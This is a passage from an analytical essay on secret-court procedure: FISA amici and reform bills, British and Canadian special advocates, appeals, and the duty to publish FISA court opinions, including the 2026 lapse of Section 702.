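The average of about 20 errors that Chin cites comes from this audit, published in March 2020. The worst application had about 65. These figures include discrepancies of every size, even wrong dates and misspelled names, and Horowitz did not judge how many would have mattered to a court. The Justice Department and the FBI then reviewed the same 29 applications and acknowledged 209 errors. They considered four of these material, meaning that the errors might have affected the court's decision.

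So most of the errors were small, and the Page applications were probably much worse than average. But the department was judging its own work. Checking each statement against a document can reveal false or unsupported claims, but not whether the agent left out something favourable to the target, and the worst faults in the Page applications were omissions. Field offices also got advance notice of the department's routine reviews, so they could put the files in order first.

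A further report in September 2021 found more than 400 failures to follow the filing procedure in the 29 applications. It also found missing or incomplete files for around 180 of the more than 7,000 applications the court approved between January 2015 and March 2020. These were under 3 per cent of the total, but nobody could fully repeat the check on them.

### David Kris and the FBI's plan

After Horowitz's first report, Judge Collyer ordered the government to explain how it would make its applications reliable. On January 10, 2020, the FBI proposed new forms, training and checklists. The same day Judge Boasberg, who had just succeeded Collyer as presiding judge, appointed David Kris as amicus to assess the response.

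Under President Obama, Kris had run the Justice Department's National Security Division, which prepares FISA applications. He had also co-written a standard legal treatise on surveillance. Some Republicans objected to his appointment because he had publicly defended the FBI's handling of the Page applications in 2018. His former job and his defense of the FBI made him close to the worst case for anyone worried about insiders.

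Five days later he told the court that the FBI's plan was insufficient. He suggested that the agents who knew a case best should swear to the facts, instead of headquarters staff who relied on what those agents told them. He also wanted the Justice Department to do more reviews and to look for facts that agents had left out. In March, Boasberg took up several of his suggestions and also barred officials under disciplinary or criminal review for their FISA work from preparing applications during that review.

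Kris's case is evidence against the assumption that former officials will defend their old colleagues, though one case does not settle whether they make good adversaries. His experience probably helped, since he knew how applications moved between field offices, headquarters and the Justice Department. His task also suited an amicus, because he could assess a procedure for getting the facts right by reading the plan and applying what he knew, without having to discover whether any particular fact was true.

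### Counsel for applications that target Americans

Congress responded to the Page case in the 2024 Act by requiring the presiding judge to assign an attorney when the government seeks electronic surveillance of a United States person. The attorney analyses the evidence, recommends approving, denying or modifying the application, and can suggest that the government supply more information or that the court impose conditions.

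This reaches the individual cases in which amici have hardly ever appeared, and the judge does not need to notice a new legal question first. But *Title 50* does not require the attorney to come from outside the court or to have any background in civil liberties. The duty covers applications for electronic surveillance but not, for example, for physical searches. The attorney has a right to review the application but not the FBI's files.

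An attorney assigned to the Page case might have asked who had paid for Steele's work, what the FBI knew about his sources, and whether any other agency had dealt with Page. An honest answer to the last question would have changed the application considerably. But such questions are less useful against deception than against carelessness, and Clinesmith's altered email shows that the answer might have been dishonest, or that the person giving it might have believed something false.

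Other recent rules put pressure on the people who supply the facts. A senior official must now certify that none of the sworn facts came solely from a political organization, or from research it paid for, unless the application clearly identifies that organization. The court must have its hearings transcribed. Officials who intentionally commit misconduct before the court face at least suspension without pay or dismissal. These rules could deter some errors, but somebody still has to find an error before anyone can be penalized for it.

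### The Lee–Leahy amendment

Senators Mike Lee, a Republican, and Patrick Leahy, the Democrat who had once wanted a special advocate, proposed a more thorough reform in 2020. Their amendment would have brought amici into more of the important cases, including those involving public officials, political candidates, religious or political organizations, and the media. Amici would have received more of the underlying material, including evidence the government held that favoured the target. They could also have asked the FISA court to send a legal question to the Court of Review. The government would have needed court-approved procedures for keeping its applications accurate.

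The Senate adopted the amendment by 77 votes to 19 in May 2020, but Congress never passed the bill it was attached to. The Justice Department opposed the amended bill, arguing that the changes together would weaken its ability to track terrorists and spies, and said the Attorney General would recommend a veto. Because the department was objecting to several provisions, its statement is weak evidence about the effect of the amici provisions alone. Lee offered the text again in April 2024, this time with Senator Peter Welch. The Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2024) lists it among the amendments senators agreed to consider, but it did not become part of the 2024 Act.

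Judge Bates's objections about delay and candour apply with some force to a lawyer who can see evidence about informants, so Goitein's view that there is "no legitimate argument" against the amendment is too strong. Still, the vote shows that the idea had wide support in both parties only five months after the Page report.

### The bills of 2026

Several proposals in 2026 built on the amendment. The most ambitious is the Government Surveillance Reform Act, which Lee, Wyden and two other senators introduced on March 12 (U.S. Senate, *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026*, 2026). The House text is *H.R. 7901* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

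This bill would reverse the present default. A judge would have to appoint an amicus with privacy expertise for every application, unless the judge found in writing that it involved none of six things: a new or significant legal question, a significant constitutional concern, a sensitive investigation, a new programme or technology, the renewal of a surveillance programme, or any other privacy issue that made an appointment appropriate. Under this rule, Judge Saylor could not have declined to appoint an amicus because the answer was obvious, since he accepted that the question before him was significant. A similar rule would apply to technical experts. In Section 702 reviews, the judge could not decline to make an appointment.

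The bill would also repeal the limit on issues, the preference for amici with both kinds of expertise, and the restriction to United States persons. An amicus could ask permission to raise any new or significant privacy issue, whether or not the judge had mentioned it. The summary in *Government Surveillance Reform Act of 2026* (Office of Senator Lee, 2026) describes amici doing this even when the court has not asked them to take part in a matter, but the bill itself gives the power only to an amicus the court has already appointed.

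The bill would entitle amici to the application and its supporting materials, and to unredacted copies of the relevant decisions of both FISA courts. They could request anything else they thought relevant. Agencies would have to keep a complete file documenting every factual claim, and the court could order the government to produce supporting documents if an amicus asked. Only this proposal deals directly with the problem in the Page case, although the amicus would still need a reason to ask and the judge would still have to agree.

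Representative Andy Biggs proposed a version closer to current law in April, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026). It lists similar kinds of case and adds any other case involving the activities of a United States person. But it keeps the words "in the opinion of the court" and lets the judge find that an appointment is not appropriate, so Saylor could have ruled the same way under it. It also keeps the limit on the issues an amicus may address, but lets the amicus ask permission to go beyond it.

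The U.S. Senate's June draft of the *Foreign Intelligence Accountability Act* (2026) would change who chooses the panel but leave triggers, access and appeals unchanged. Leaders of each chamber would send the presiding judges a list of at least six candidates, with the consent of the other party's leader. The judges would have to designate at least eight people, up from five, and give the "highest preference" to those on the lists or recommended by members of the privacy board. Representative Chip Roy had proposed a similar scheme in another *Amendment to H.R. 8035* (2026). Judges would no longer choose the panel alone, but they would still decide which member got which case. The change could also draw the panel into party politics, though the consent requirement should keep out the most partisan candidates.

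| Proposal | When a judge must appoint | Access | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current law | New or significant legal question, and Section 702 reviews, with exceptions | Materials the court finds relevant | The court may refer a question itself |
| Lee–Leahy, 2020 | Also cases on politics, religion and the media | Adds evidence favouring the target | Amicus may ask for a referral |
| Biggs, 2026 | Longer list, but the judge decides what qualifies | Application, supporting materials and unredacted precedents | Amicus may ask; a refusal needs written reasons |
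| Government Surveillance Reform Act, 2026 | Every application, unless the judge makes a written finding | As Biggs, plus factual files if the court orders it | As Biggs |
| Senate draft, June 2026 | No change | No change | No change |

The review provisions avoid much of the constitutional doubt about appeals by amici, because the amicus can only request review and the court decides whether to refer the question. A judge may be reluctant to invite a higher court to correct a ruling the judge has just made, but having to explain a refusal in writing would at least make that reluctance harder to hide.

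Bates's point about workload is less pressing than it was in 2014, because the FISA court received only about seven applications a week in 2024. The court could manage seven short written findings a week but not seven full rounds of argument like the one in the Jeffress order, so the workload would depend largely on how readily judges found applications routine. The court would still have to act quickly, and within any statutory deadline, which should help in an emergency.

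None of these proposals had become law by late November 2026. The Senate referred its version of the Government Surveillance Reform Act to the Judiciary Committee. Lee's separate reform bill with Senator Richard Durbin, the *Security And Freedom Enhancement Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), went onto the Senate's calendar on April 14. The House voted 235 to 191 on April 29 to extend Section 702 for three years (Michigan Public, *House extends a controversial spy tool, but Senate path is unclear*, 2026), but an attempt to advance an extension failed in the Senate in June (Common Dreams, 2026). Supporters of renewal then turned to the annual defence bill, a plan that Baratta's *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (2026) attributes to Senator Mike Rounds. The rules on amici are in a permanent part of FISA, so the lapse of Section 702 did not repeal them, and the limit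 on issues still applies to any amicus the court appoints.

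## Hearing from the people affected: special advocates in Britain and Canada

A FISA amicus argues for the privacy of people the amicus has never met and cannot ask whether the government's facts are right. In some secret hearings, Britain and Canada instead use a special advocate, a cleared lawyer who represents the interests of a named person excluded from the hearing. The advocate can usually talk to that person before reading the secret evidence. Both countries have debated for years how much the advocate and the excluded person may say to each other afterwards.

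### From Chahal to the Justice and Security Act

In 1990 the British government decided to deport Karamjit Singh Chahal, a Sikh separatist, to India on national security grounds. He could put his case only to a panel whose advice did not bind the minister. According to The Justice Gap, a legal magazine, the panel did not have to tell people much, if anything, about the allegations and did not let them bring a lawyer. In *Chahal v United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that this was not an adequate review. The judges thought a state could protect its sources and still give the person a fairer hearing. They pointed to Canada, where a security-cleared lawyer could question witnesses in place of the person excluded from the hearing.

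Parliament responded in 1997 by creating the Special Immigration Appeals Commission, a court for deportation and similar cases. The commission can base its decision on closed material, which the person appealing never sees, after a special advocate has had a chance to challenge it in a closed session.

After September 11, Parliament let the government detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely if it could not deport them. In *Al-Libi v Home Office & others*, the High Court judge Chamberlain (2026) recounts that several detainees at first refused to take part because the government's law officers appointed the special advocates and also advised the ministers who were detaining them. After a parliamentary inquiry in 2005, the government agreed to let excluded people nominate a special advocate from a list of cleared lawyers. They now nearly always do, whereas people affected by a FISA order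 have no say in who the amicus is.

The Justice and Security Act 2013 extended closed hearings to ordinary civil cases in the higher courts. Until then, a government that wanted to keep a document secret in a damages claim normally had to remove it from the case, so that neither side could use it. Ministers complained that this forced them to pay people whose claims they could have defeated. In cases under the Act, the excluded person is often suing the government rather than resisting deportation or detention. David Anderson, who then reviewed terrorism laws for the government, accepted that the closed procedure was preferable in a small number of cases "for all its inadequacies". The government quoted this remark in support of its bill.

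### How contact ends

Sir Duncan Ouseley, a retired High Court judge, describes the procedure in the Ministry of Justice's *Independent report on the operation of closed material procedure* (2022). Suppose the government cancels a woman's passport, saying she planned to join a terrorist group abroad, and she sues.

1. The government asks the High Court for a declaration that it may apply to withhold material from her. The Attorney General appoints a special advocate.
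2. Until the government hands over its secret papers, the advocate can talk freely to the woman and her own lawyers. They have to guess what the papers will contain.
3. The government gives the advocate the papers. From then on the advocate needs permission to communicate with her, her lawyers or almost anyone else outside the closed case.
4. She can still send the advocate whatever she likes. The advocate can acknowledge her letter but cannot answer it.
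5. If the advocate wants to ask her something, the court shows the proposed message to the government, which can object. The judge then decides, and must block anything that would damage national security.

The advocate can therefore question the person affected only before reading the government's papers, when the advocate doesn't yet know what to ask. If the court has two advocates, the government can give the papers to one while the other keeps talking to that person, but the advocate who has read the papers cannot tell the other what they contain.

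Asking for permission also puts the advocate at a tactical disadvantage, because it shows the government which part of its case the advocate doubts. The two sides have developed ways to reduce this problem. Special advocates can agree routine messages directly with the government without going to the judge, and a government team that is not working on the case can clear confidential ones. Even so, the advocates told Ouseley that the government quite often refused messages on the grounds that they revealed how strong the secret case was. It was more likely to refuse a message that would encourage the claimant.

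### What a gist has to say

A gist gives the excluded person something to answer. In *A v United Kingdom* (2009), a case brought by men detained under the law passed after September 11, the European Court of Human Rights explained how much a gist must contain. The court accepted that a special advocate could partly make up for secrecy, but not if the detainee knew too little to give the advocate useful instructions.

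The court gave the example of an allegation that a man had attended a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates. He could offer an alibi or another reason for being there without learning who had reported him. The court contrasted this with the cases of two men accused of raising money for terrorists. The government had told them about the money but kept secret the evidence connecting it to terrorism, the part they needed to answer. The court found that they and two others had not had a fair chance to challenge their detention.

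A few months later the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied this reasoning to control orders, which imposed curfews and other restrictions on terrorism suspects. In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*, the Lords held that a suspect must know enough about the allegations to give effective instructions, although the sources and details can stay secret. If the government discloses only general assertions and its case depends decisively on closed material, the hearing is unfair, however convincing that material is. Lord Hoffmann thought the European court was wrong but felt bound to follow it. The government later revoked AF's control order because it would not disclose more.

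The suspected agent in Chicago shows how difficult it can be to draft a gist. Suppose an informant at a foreign consulate has reported seeing him give an envelope to an intelligence officer in a back office at three o'clock on March 4. If the gist were only "You have been in contact with a foreign intelligence service," it would protect the informant, but the man could do no more than deny it. A gist of "You visited the consulate in February and March to pass information to an intelligence officer" would let him reply that he had gone to renew his mother's passport, and name the clerk who served him. If the gist also included the envelope, the office and the time, he could probably work out who the informant was.

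The right to such a gist does not extend to every case. Ouseley found that judges commonly do not apply the *AF (No 3)* standard when someone sues under the 2013 Act. They must still consider ordering a summary, but it cannot include anything that would damage national security. Where the standard does apply, a judge can refuse to let the government withhold information even if releasing it would damage national security. The government can then keep the information secret only if it stops relying on it or concedes the point, and sometimes the whole case.

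Much of this is negotiated. The advocate lists the passages the excluded person should see, the government answers each request, and the judge decides whatever they cannot settle. In the High Court's *R (Witness IIA126) v Chair of the Independent Inquiry Relating to Afghanistan* (2026), special advocates for Afghan families reached an agreement that turned some closed material into gists the claimant could use. The judge had to rule on the rest, and described the public interest in keeping it secret as "extremely high".

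### Canada borrows the idea back

Canada already had lawyers like the ones the European court admired. They worked for the Security Intelligence Review Committee, which oversaw the country's intelligence service and examined some immigration cases. They could hear the secret evidence and then question the person concerned again, as long as they did not reveal what they had learned. *Secret Evidence*, a report by the British law reform group JUSTICE, includes these lawyers among the origins of the special advocate.

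A new immigration law removed the committee from these cases in 2002. Under that law, ministers could sign a security certificate against a non-citizen they considered dangerous. A Federal Court judge then decided whether the certificate was reasonable. If necessary, the judge could hear secret evidence from the government alone, and the person received a summary.

In *Charkaoui v Canada* (2007), the Supreme Court unanimously held that this procedure violated the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin accepted that the judges did their best to test the evidence, but they depended on what ministers gave them and could not replace the scrutiny of someone who knew the case from the other side. Parliament also had less harmful options, including the lawyers the committee had used and the British special advocates. The court gave Parliament a year to change the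 law.

The 2008 statute requires the judge to appoint a special advocate, normally the one the person asks for. The advocate can dispute the need for secrecy, challenge the evidence and cross-examine witnesses. The person is not the advocate's client, but the law protects what they tell each other as though they were lawyer and client. But after receiving the secret information, the advocate can communicate about the case only with the judge's permission and on the judge's conditions.

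Mohamed Harkat, an Algerian refugee, argued that this was still unfair. In *Canada v Harkat* (2014), the Supreme Court upheld the statute but told judges to use their powers generously and normally allow communication unless ministers show a real, not speculative, risk of harmful disclosure. The person must always receive enough information to understand the essence of the case and guide both the special advocate and their own lawyer. If ministers cannot provide that safely, they have to withdraw the evidence, even if the certificate then fails. British judges must also block damaging disclosures, but the British rules do not tell them to presume that a message should go through.

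Ministers signed new certificates against five men when the 2008 statute took effect, and three of the certificates eventually failed. Adil Charkaoui's collapsed in 2009 after ministers withdrew evidence that a judge had ordered them to disclose to him. Later that year a judge found the certificate against Hassan Almrei unreasonable, although the Federal Court had upheld an earlier one against him in 2001, when there was no special advocate. The two Almrei rulings are close to a before-and-after comparison of the system with and without special advocates, but the evidence against him had aged by eight years. The Supreme Court's second *Charkaoui* judgment, in 2008, had also required the intelligence service to keep its original notes and give them to the judge, so the special advocates could use more than the evidence ministers had chosen.

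### How well the British system has worked

The most thorough study of the British system is Ouseley's review, which covered the first five years of the 2013 Act. The government or another party applied for closed proceedings 54 times, 35 in England and Wales and 19 in Northern Ireland. Judges granted most of the applications, which Ouseley took as a sign that the cases merited closed proceedings. But the figures would look much the same if judges had simply found the government's arguments hard to resist. Judges could also revoke a declaration allowing closed proceedings if it was no longer in the interests of justice, but never did. Ouseley suggested that the prospect of a judge reconsidering the declaration may already have affected how both sides approached disclosure.

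Use of the procedure rose sharply for a time. The Ministry of Justice's *Report on the use of closed material procedure* (2026) for the year to June 2024 lists 38 applications and 28 declarations. Its report for the following year lists 13 applications and 16 declarations, some of which answered earlier applications. Eleven of the 13 applications were in cases about Afghans seeking relocation to Britain or related decisions. Judges again revoked no declarations. The cases can be very slow. In one from Northern Ireland, the police applied for closed proceedings in January 2016, and the court dismissed the claims only in 2025.

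The outcomes make it hard to tell how much difference the advocates made. No damages claim in Ouseley's review had gone to trial, because nearly all had settled. The special advocates argued that the Act had therefore failed, since ministers had wanted it in order to fight such claims. Ouseley replied that nobody outside the confidential negotiations knew why the parties had settled. But he noticed that they often settled after the disclosure arguments had finished and before the government had to release anything. This timing suggests the advocates' work on disclosure gave the claimants some leverage, though delay and legal costs would also have encouraged both sides to settle.

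There is better evidence that closed material can help the excluded party. In 2019 the Court of Appeal ruled for a campaign group challenging British arms sales to Saudi Arabia. Ouseley concluded that the group could not have won without the closed evidence, which rebutted the usual presumption that officials had acted properly. The judges would probably never have seen that evidence under the older procedure.

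Ouseley concluded that the Act was broadly doing what Parliament had intended, but agreed with many of the special advocates' complaints about how they had to work. The government had promised them a searchable database of closed judgments but failed to provide one during the five years he studied. Training had almost stopped. Special advocates in Northern Ireland had to travel to government premises to read the papers. Special advocates could call their own witnesses but had done so in only one case, when they called experts. The government also kept them out of settlement talks, where its lawyers could describe the strength of the secret case with nobody present who could contradict them.

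The government blamed some of the delay on excessive requests from the advocates. Its submission to the review was still unpublished in December 2021, when the special advocates published a reply to it (UK Human Rights Blog, *Secret Justice Review*, 2021). Ouseley said he could not decide who was at fault.

By April 2024 the government had still not responded to his 20 recommendations. Twenty-five special advocates, most of those practising in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, told the Attorney General that they could not in good conscience accept new cases until the government fixed the system, according to the UK Human Rights Blog's *Secret Justice* (2024). Two advocates still took on the *Al-Libi* case at about that time.

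The government responded at the end of May in the Ministry of Justice's *Closed material procedure* (2024). It agreed to build the database, provide more training and open an office in Belfast. It also promised to seek changes to the court rules to recognise the existing shortcuts for communication. It rejected the proposal to let special advocates attend settlement talks, arguing that the talks dealt mainly with open matters and took place in rooms that were not secure. That does not answer Ouseley's point that only one side in the talks knows how strong the secret evidence is. In the commentary *Washed-up* (2024), McCullough, a leading special advocate, expressed "profound disappointment".

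### The advocate's safe

In January 2026 the British government further damaged confidence in the system. Abu Faraj al-Libi, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay, is suing it, claiming that its intelligence agencies were complicit in his torture by the CIA. One of his special advocates, Rachel Toney, had acted in an earlier case about the same CIA prisons. She used her papers from that case to argue that the agencies should search more widely for evidence, and in December 2025 the judge ruled in her favour.

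Lawyers for the Secret Intelligence Service then pressed for the return of the earlier papers. On January 20 a security officer emailed Toney to say that staff would collect them that day. She replied within half an hour, asking them to come later in the week and refusing to let them take her notes. The officer had already left and did not see her reply. Three government employees, including one from the team defending the agencies against al-Libi, went through her safe while she was out. They took her files and notes and deleted a folder from her secure laptop.

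Chamberlain found that staff at her offices had let them in, so they had not broken in, and that no opposing lawyer had read the papers, which were in sealed bags. He accepted that the intelligence service had real security reasons for wanting the papers back. But he found no basis for its lawyers' suggestion that she might deserve to be referred to her security vetting officer or professional regulator. He called the presence of someone from the opposing team "glaringly inappropriate". The government apologised, returned everything and began writing new rules on how it collects such papers.

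This is a serious warning for any system of cleared adversaries. The excluded man trusted Toney and a judge supported her, but she still depended on her opponent for her clearance, her computer and permission to keep her papers. The judgment also requires special advocates to get permission from the court or from whoever supplied the closed documents before using them in another case. That protection is sensible, but it makes it harder for experienced advocates to use what they know.

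### What contact adds and what it reveals

The Carter Page applications are the clearest example of what an amicus misses by not having a client. Page knew about his dealings with the CIA, which the FBI had left out of the applications. A special advocate who could describe the allegation to him in general terms might have learned of them within minutes.

Nobody could have asked him without telling him that he was under investigation. Special advocates work best when the person already knows about the decision, as with a cancelled passport, a deportation order or a researcher's request that an AI system has refused. In FISA cases, the nearest equivalent comes after the government has told a defendant that it plans to use surveillance evidence at trial. Contact with the people affected would also have added little to the argument over Section 215. A telephone customer could have explained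 how it felt to have the NSA collect her records, but she had no special knowledge of what "relevant" meant in the statute.

Even a careful question can reveal secret information. If an advocate asks a man where he was on the evening of March 4, the man learns that the government is interested in that evening, and perhaps who told the government about it. The advocate can ask about all of March instead, or include the date among several others, but vaguer questions tend to get less useful answers. Ouseley accepted that an advocate might also reveal something by a gesture or a silence.

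He had seen no evidence that any special advocate had ever accidentally disclosed secret material. That is reassuring about the lawyers, but they had worked under rules that prevented most conversations in which they could have slipped. The lack of known disclosures therefore supports unrestricted contact less than it supports the Canadian approach, in which a judge considers each proposed contact and expects the government to show a real risk.

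## Appealing and publishing decisions without revealing the secret

A lawyer who opposes the government in a secret hearing may lose even with the better argument. In an ordinary court, the losing side can appeal, and anyone can read the opinion and criticize it. The FISA court has weaker versions of both protections. The government, a company or the court itself can take a ruling to a higher court, but an amicus cannot. The executive branch decides how much of the ruling the public may read.

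### Reaching the Court of Review

When a FISA judge refuses an application, the U.S. Code requires the judge to write down every reason immediately. The government can then ask the FISA court to send the record under seal to the Court of Review, and can go on to the Supreme Court if it loses again. It cannot take the same application to another FISA judge, although all eleven judges may hear it together.

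A company that receives a Section 702 directive can petition the FISA court to change it or set it aside. A judge from a pool of three who live near Washington reviews the petition in private, and either side can appeal the decision.

Neither route helps when the government wins and no company objects, which is the usual outcome. Congress therefore added a third route in 2015. After issuing an order, the FISA court must certify a question of law to the Court of Review if it decides that its judges need a uniform answer or that review would serve the interests of justice. The Court of Review can answer the question with binding instructions or take over the whole case. It can also certify questions to the Supreme Court.

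Certification can give a ruling for the government a second hearing, with someone to argue against it. The first certified question, in 2016, concerned the digits people press after a call connects. Some are phone numbers, as when a caller uses a calling card, but others are bank account numbers or passwords. The government wanted to collect all of them with a device meant to record only dialling information. The FISA court allowed this but asked the Court of Review to check its decision. The Court of Review appointed Marc Zwillinger as amicus, then ruled for the government.

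The Court of Review gets a certified question only if the FISA court sends one. The FISA court "shall" certify a question under the statute, but as with the duty to appoint an amicus, this applies only once the court has decided that the condition is met. A judge who was confident enough to rule without an amicus will probably also see no need for the Court of Review. Certification comes after the order, so the surveillance can continue in the meantime unless a judge pauses it.

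### Asking for review without a right to appeal

Amici have suffered no injury of their own, so they lack standing to appeal. The Congressional Research Service doubts that Congress could fix this by statute. It also sees a problem with 2023 bills that would have let an amicus petition the FISA court to certify a question. If judges had to decide every petition, an amicus would have something like a party's right to be heard, and the court might be ruling on matters outside the dispute before it.

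As an alternative, it suggests that Congress could let the Court of Review take up FISA court decisions at its own discretion and give amici a way to suggest decisions for it to examine. The Court of Review would choose whether to consider a suggestion.

Suppose an amicus had appeared before Judge Howard in 2006, argued that the NSA could not receive records meant for the FBI, and lost. Under the certification rule, the amicus would have had to persuade Judge Howard that his own ruling needed review. The Congressional Research Service's version would let three judges who had taken no part in the ruling decide that. This seems the better design, and it gives the amicus no power to force anyone to act.

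It would still miss cases without an amicus. Nobody outside the government had seen Judge Collyer's 2017 decision on upstream searches, so no outsider could have suggested that the Court of Review look at it. To catch such cases, the Court of Review would have to read the FISA court's significant opinions itself. That would add work for its three part-time judges, but probably a manageable amount.

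### The duty to publish

Before 2015, publication depended largely on the judge and the executive branch. Judge Eagan's 2013 opinion on phone records came out because Eagan asked for its publication and officials then agreed to release most of it. The USA FREEDOM Act turned this practice into a duty, which the U.S. Code sets out in three parts:

- The Director of National Intelligence, in consultation with the Attorney General, must review every decision of either FISA court that contains "a significant construction or interpretation of any provision of law".
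- The Director must then make the decision public "to the greatest extent practicable". A version with passages blacked out is enough.
- The Director may withhold a decision completely if national security, or the protection of properly classified sources or methods, makes that necessary. The Director must then publish an unclassified statement, written by the Attorney General, that summarizes the legal interpretation and, as far as security allows, the context in which it arose.

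The unclassified statement is the closest American equivalent of a gist, but it informs the public rather than one excluded person. A summary can explain what a statute means without revealing whom the government is watching. For example, if the FISA court ruled that working for a foreign government's television station does not by itself make a reporter an "agent of a foreign power", officials could publish that conclusion and withhold everything about the reporter and the station.

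The weakness is that the Attorney General, whose own lawyers argued the case and may have lost it, writes the summary. In Britain, a special advocate can dispute the wording of a gist and a judge can settle the dispute, but the American statute gives neither the amicus nor the judge a role in drafting the summary. The summary must carry a notice that it is not part of the court's opinion, so readers will at least know that the account is not the court's. Letting the judge who wrote the opinion correct the draft would be a simple improvement, and would not reveal secret material to anyone new.

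The publication duty also covers only court decisions. *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a speech in which Senator Wyden described another example of "secret law" related to Section 702, which he said directly affected Americans' privacy. He had asked several administrations to declassify it, and all had refused or not yet replied. He did not say whether a court had written it. If it is a legal opinion from inside the executive branch, the duty does not apply.

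Congress sees more than the public does. Under the 2024 Act, party leaders and the senior members of the intelligence and judiciary committees may attend hearings of both FISA courts or send cleared staff, but they cannot tell voters what they heard.

### A redacted defeat

The unnamed company's victory over the government in the FISA court and the Court of Review shows what publication can achieve and how redaction can limit it. The dispute was over whether the company was an "electronic communication service provider". Section 702 let the government give directives only to such providers. The statute defined them as telephone carriers, email and messaging services, remote computing services, and any other *communication* service provider with access to communications, and the company argued that it was none of these.

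The FISA court agreed in 2022, and so did the Court of Review in 2023. The Court of Review added that if the government wanted a broader definition, it should ask Congress. Officials then published both opinions with the company's name and the nature of its business blacked out.

In April 2024 Congress widened the definition. The Congressional Research Service reports that commentators believe Congress was responding to these rulings. The new text covers any other *service* provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It exempts hotels and other public accommodation, homes, community facilities and restaurants. Critics argued that the new text could cover almost any business with a router or a server. Supporters replied that the exemptions mattered, and that a company still had to be able to supply the communications of foreigners abroad.

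In some ways this is how the system should work. The government lost, legislators learned of the loss, and they changed the law in a public vote instead of leaving officials to stretch the old wording in secret. Under the system that approved the phone records programme in 2006, the public would probably not have known that the question existed.

But most people could not tell what problem the new words were meant to solve. The *New York Times* reported that month that the company ran a data centre, and the statute does not mention data centres. Naming them would have allowed a narrower definition. The Justice Department instead promised the Senate that it would use the new power only for the type of provider in the litigation. Only people who knew what had been redacted could tell what the limits of that promise were.

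The usual distinction between law and operations is hard to apply here. The company's name is an operational fact, and the public loses little when officials hide it. The kind of company is both an operational fact and part of the law. Foreign targets could learn from it which services the government wants to tap, and every similar business could learn whether the law applies to it. Officials who black out all identifying details may therefore remove part of the rule.

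The Congressional Research Service's account of the rulings mentions no amicus. Even if one took part, the company opposed the government on its own behalf, so the result is better evidence for letting affected companies fight directives than for the panel of amici.

### The March 2026 opinion

The hardest test of the publication duty so far began on March 17, 2026, when the FISA court approved another year of surveillance under Section 702. Its opinion was still secret at the end of November. The public knows about it only from press reports and from politicians who have read it or learned of its contents.

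The 2024 Act required FBI staff to get approval from a supervisor or lawyer before searching Section 702 data for information about an American, and to record their reasons. According to the Brennan Center's *FISA Section 702* (2026), the Justice Department learned in August 2024 that the FBI had a "filtering" tool that let staff make such searches without getting approval or recording a reason. Nobody counted or audited these searches. The department later told the FISA Court that it had deactivated the tool in early 2025, and the court described the episode in an opinion that March.

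The Brennan Center, relying on reports in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, says the 2026 opinion found that the FBI had been using a second, similar tool, apparently with the Justice Department's approval. The NSA and the CIA reportedly had such tools too. If so, the official counts of searches for Americans in 2025 are too low by an unknown amount.

If an analyst opens a foreign target's messages and filters them to show only those exchanged with a woman in Ohio, the analyst has found an American's messages, whether or not the agency calls this a search. Whether the rules on searches apply is a legal question, and blacking out the names of the tools, the target and the woman would not change that. So officials could probably publish at least part of the opinion safely, though nobody outside can be sure without reading it.

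Section 702 was due to expire on April 20, but Congress postponed the expiration to June 12. Wyden wanted the opinion released before the debate on a longer renewal. The argument became personal. Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, warned of "consequences", according to The Intercept's *Ron Wyden Is Pissing Off the NSA’s Biggest Backers* (2026).

On April 30, however, Senator Ron Wyden read into the Congressional Record a letter from Cotton and the committee's senior Democrat, Mark Warner. In the letter, which Wyden's office reproduces in *Wyden Secures Commitment to Release Classified Surveillance Opinion Before FISA 702 Debate*, the two senators wrote that a declassification review was already under way and that they expected it to finish, and the opinion to be released, within 15 days. The executive branch did not release the opinion by May 15, according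 to his office's *Wyden Statement on Trump Administration Ignoring Request from Senate Intelligence Committee Leadership*.

To stay within the secrecy rules, Wyden then described the court's findings in a classified letter, which other senators and their cleared staff could read in the Senate's secure offices. He told them about it in a public letter of June 3 (Wyden, 2026). This was an improvement for senators on 2011, when many had no cleared staff, but their constituents were no better informed than they had been then.

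### The lapse of Section 702

The Senate failed to advance an extension on June 5, when seven Republicans joined Democrats in opposing it, according to CBS News' *Senate fails to extend FISA surveillance program as deadline nears* (2026). The House failed to pass a short extension on June 11, according to ABC News' *House fails to pass short-term extension of FISA* (2026). Section 702 lapsed the next day, along with the rest of Title VII of FISA, which also covered surveillance of Americans abroad.

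Secrecy alone does not explain why the government lost its statute. Members also disagreed about whether agents should need a warrant to search for Americans' messages, and Wyden's letter objected to the President's choice of an acting intelligence director as well as to the secrecy of the opinion. But the administration probably weakened its case by asking legislators to trust its compliance with the rules while withholding a court's findings about that compliance.

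Collection did not stop, because under the law that created Section 702, any order or directive in force when the section expires continues until its own end date. The Congressional Research Service explains that the FISA court keeps its oversight role for that period. Companies can still challenge directives, but the government can ask the court to enforce them and to hold a company in contempt for disobeying. Companies that comply keep their protection from lawsuits.

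This arrangement has a precedent. Yahoo was contesting directives under a temporary surveillance law when that law expired in February 2008. The FISA court decided that the directives were still valid and that it could enforce them. The Court of Review upheld the result without discussing the effect of the law's expiration.

The secret opinion therefore became unusually important. Before June 12, anyone could read the statute that authorized the programme, even without knowing how the court had applied it. After that date, the government relied on an expired statute and a year-long approval that the public could not read. The approval runs until March 2027 (Rijo, 2026, *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*), after which the government would generally need a separate court order for each target.

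In June, Cotton and Grassley, who chair the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees, asked the administration to list the targets it might lose, look for other lawful ways to watch them and, if necessary, draft an executive order to fill the gap. Surveillance under such an order might never come before the FISA court. In that case, no judge could appoint an amicus to examine it and the publication duty would not apply.

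### When the 180 days began

The 2024 Act added a time limit to the publication duty. Officials must finish reviewing a decision as soon as practicable, and no later than 180 days "after the commencement of such review". The statute sets no deadline for starting a review.

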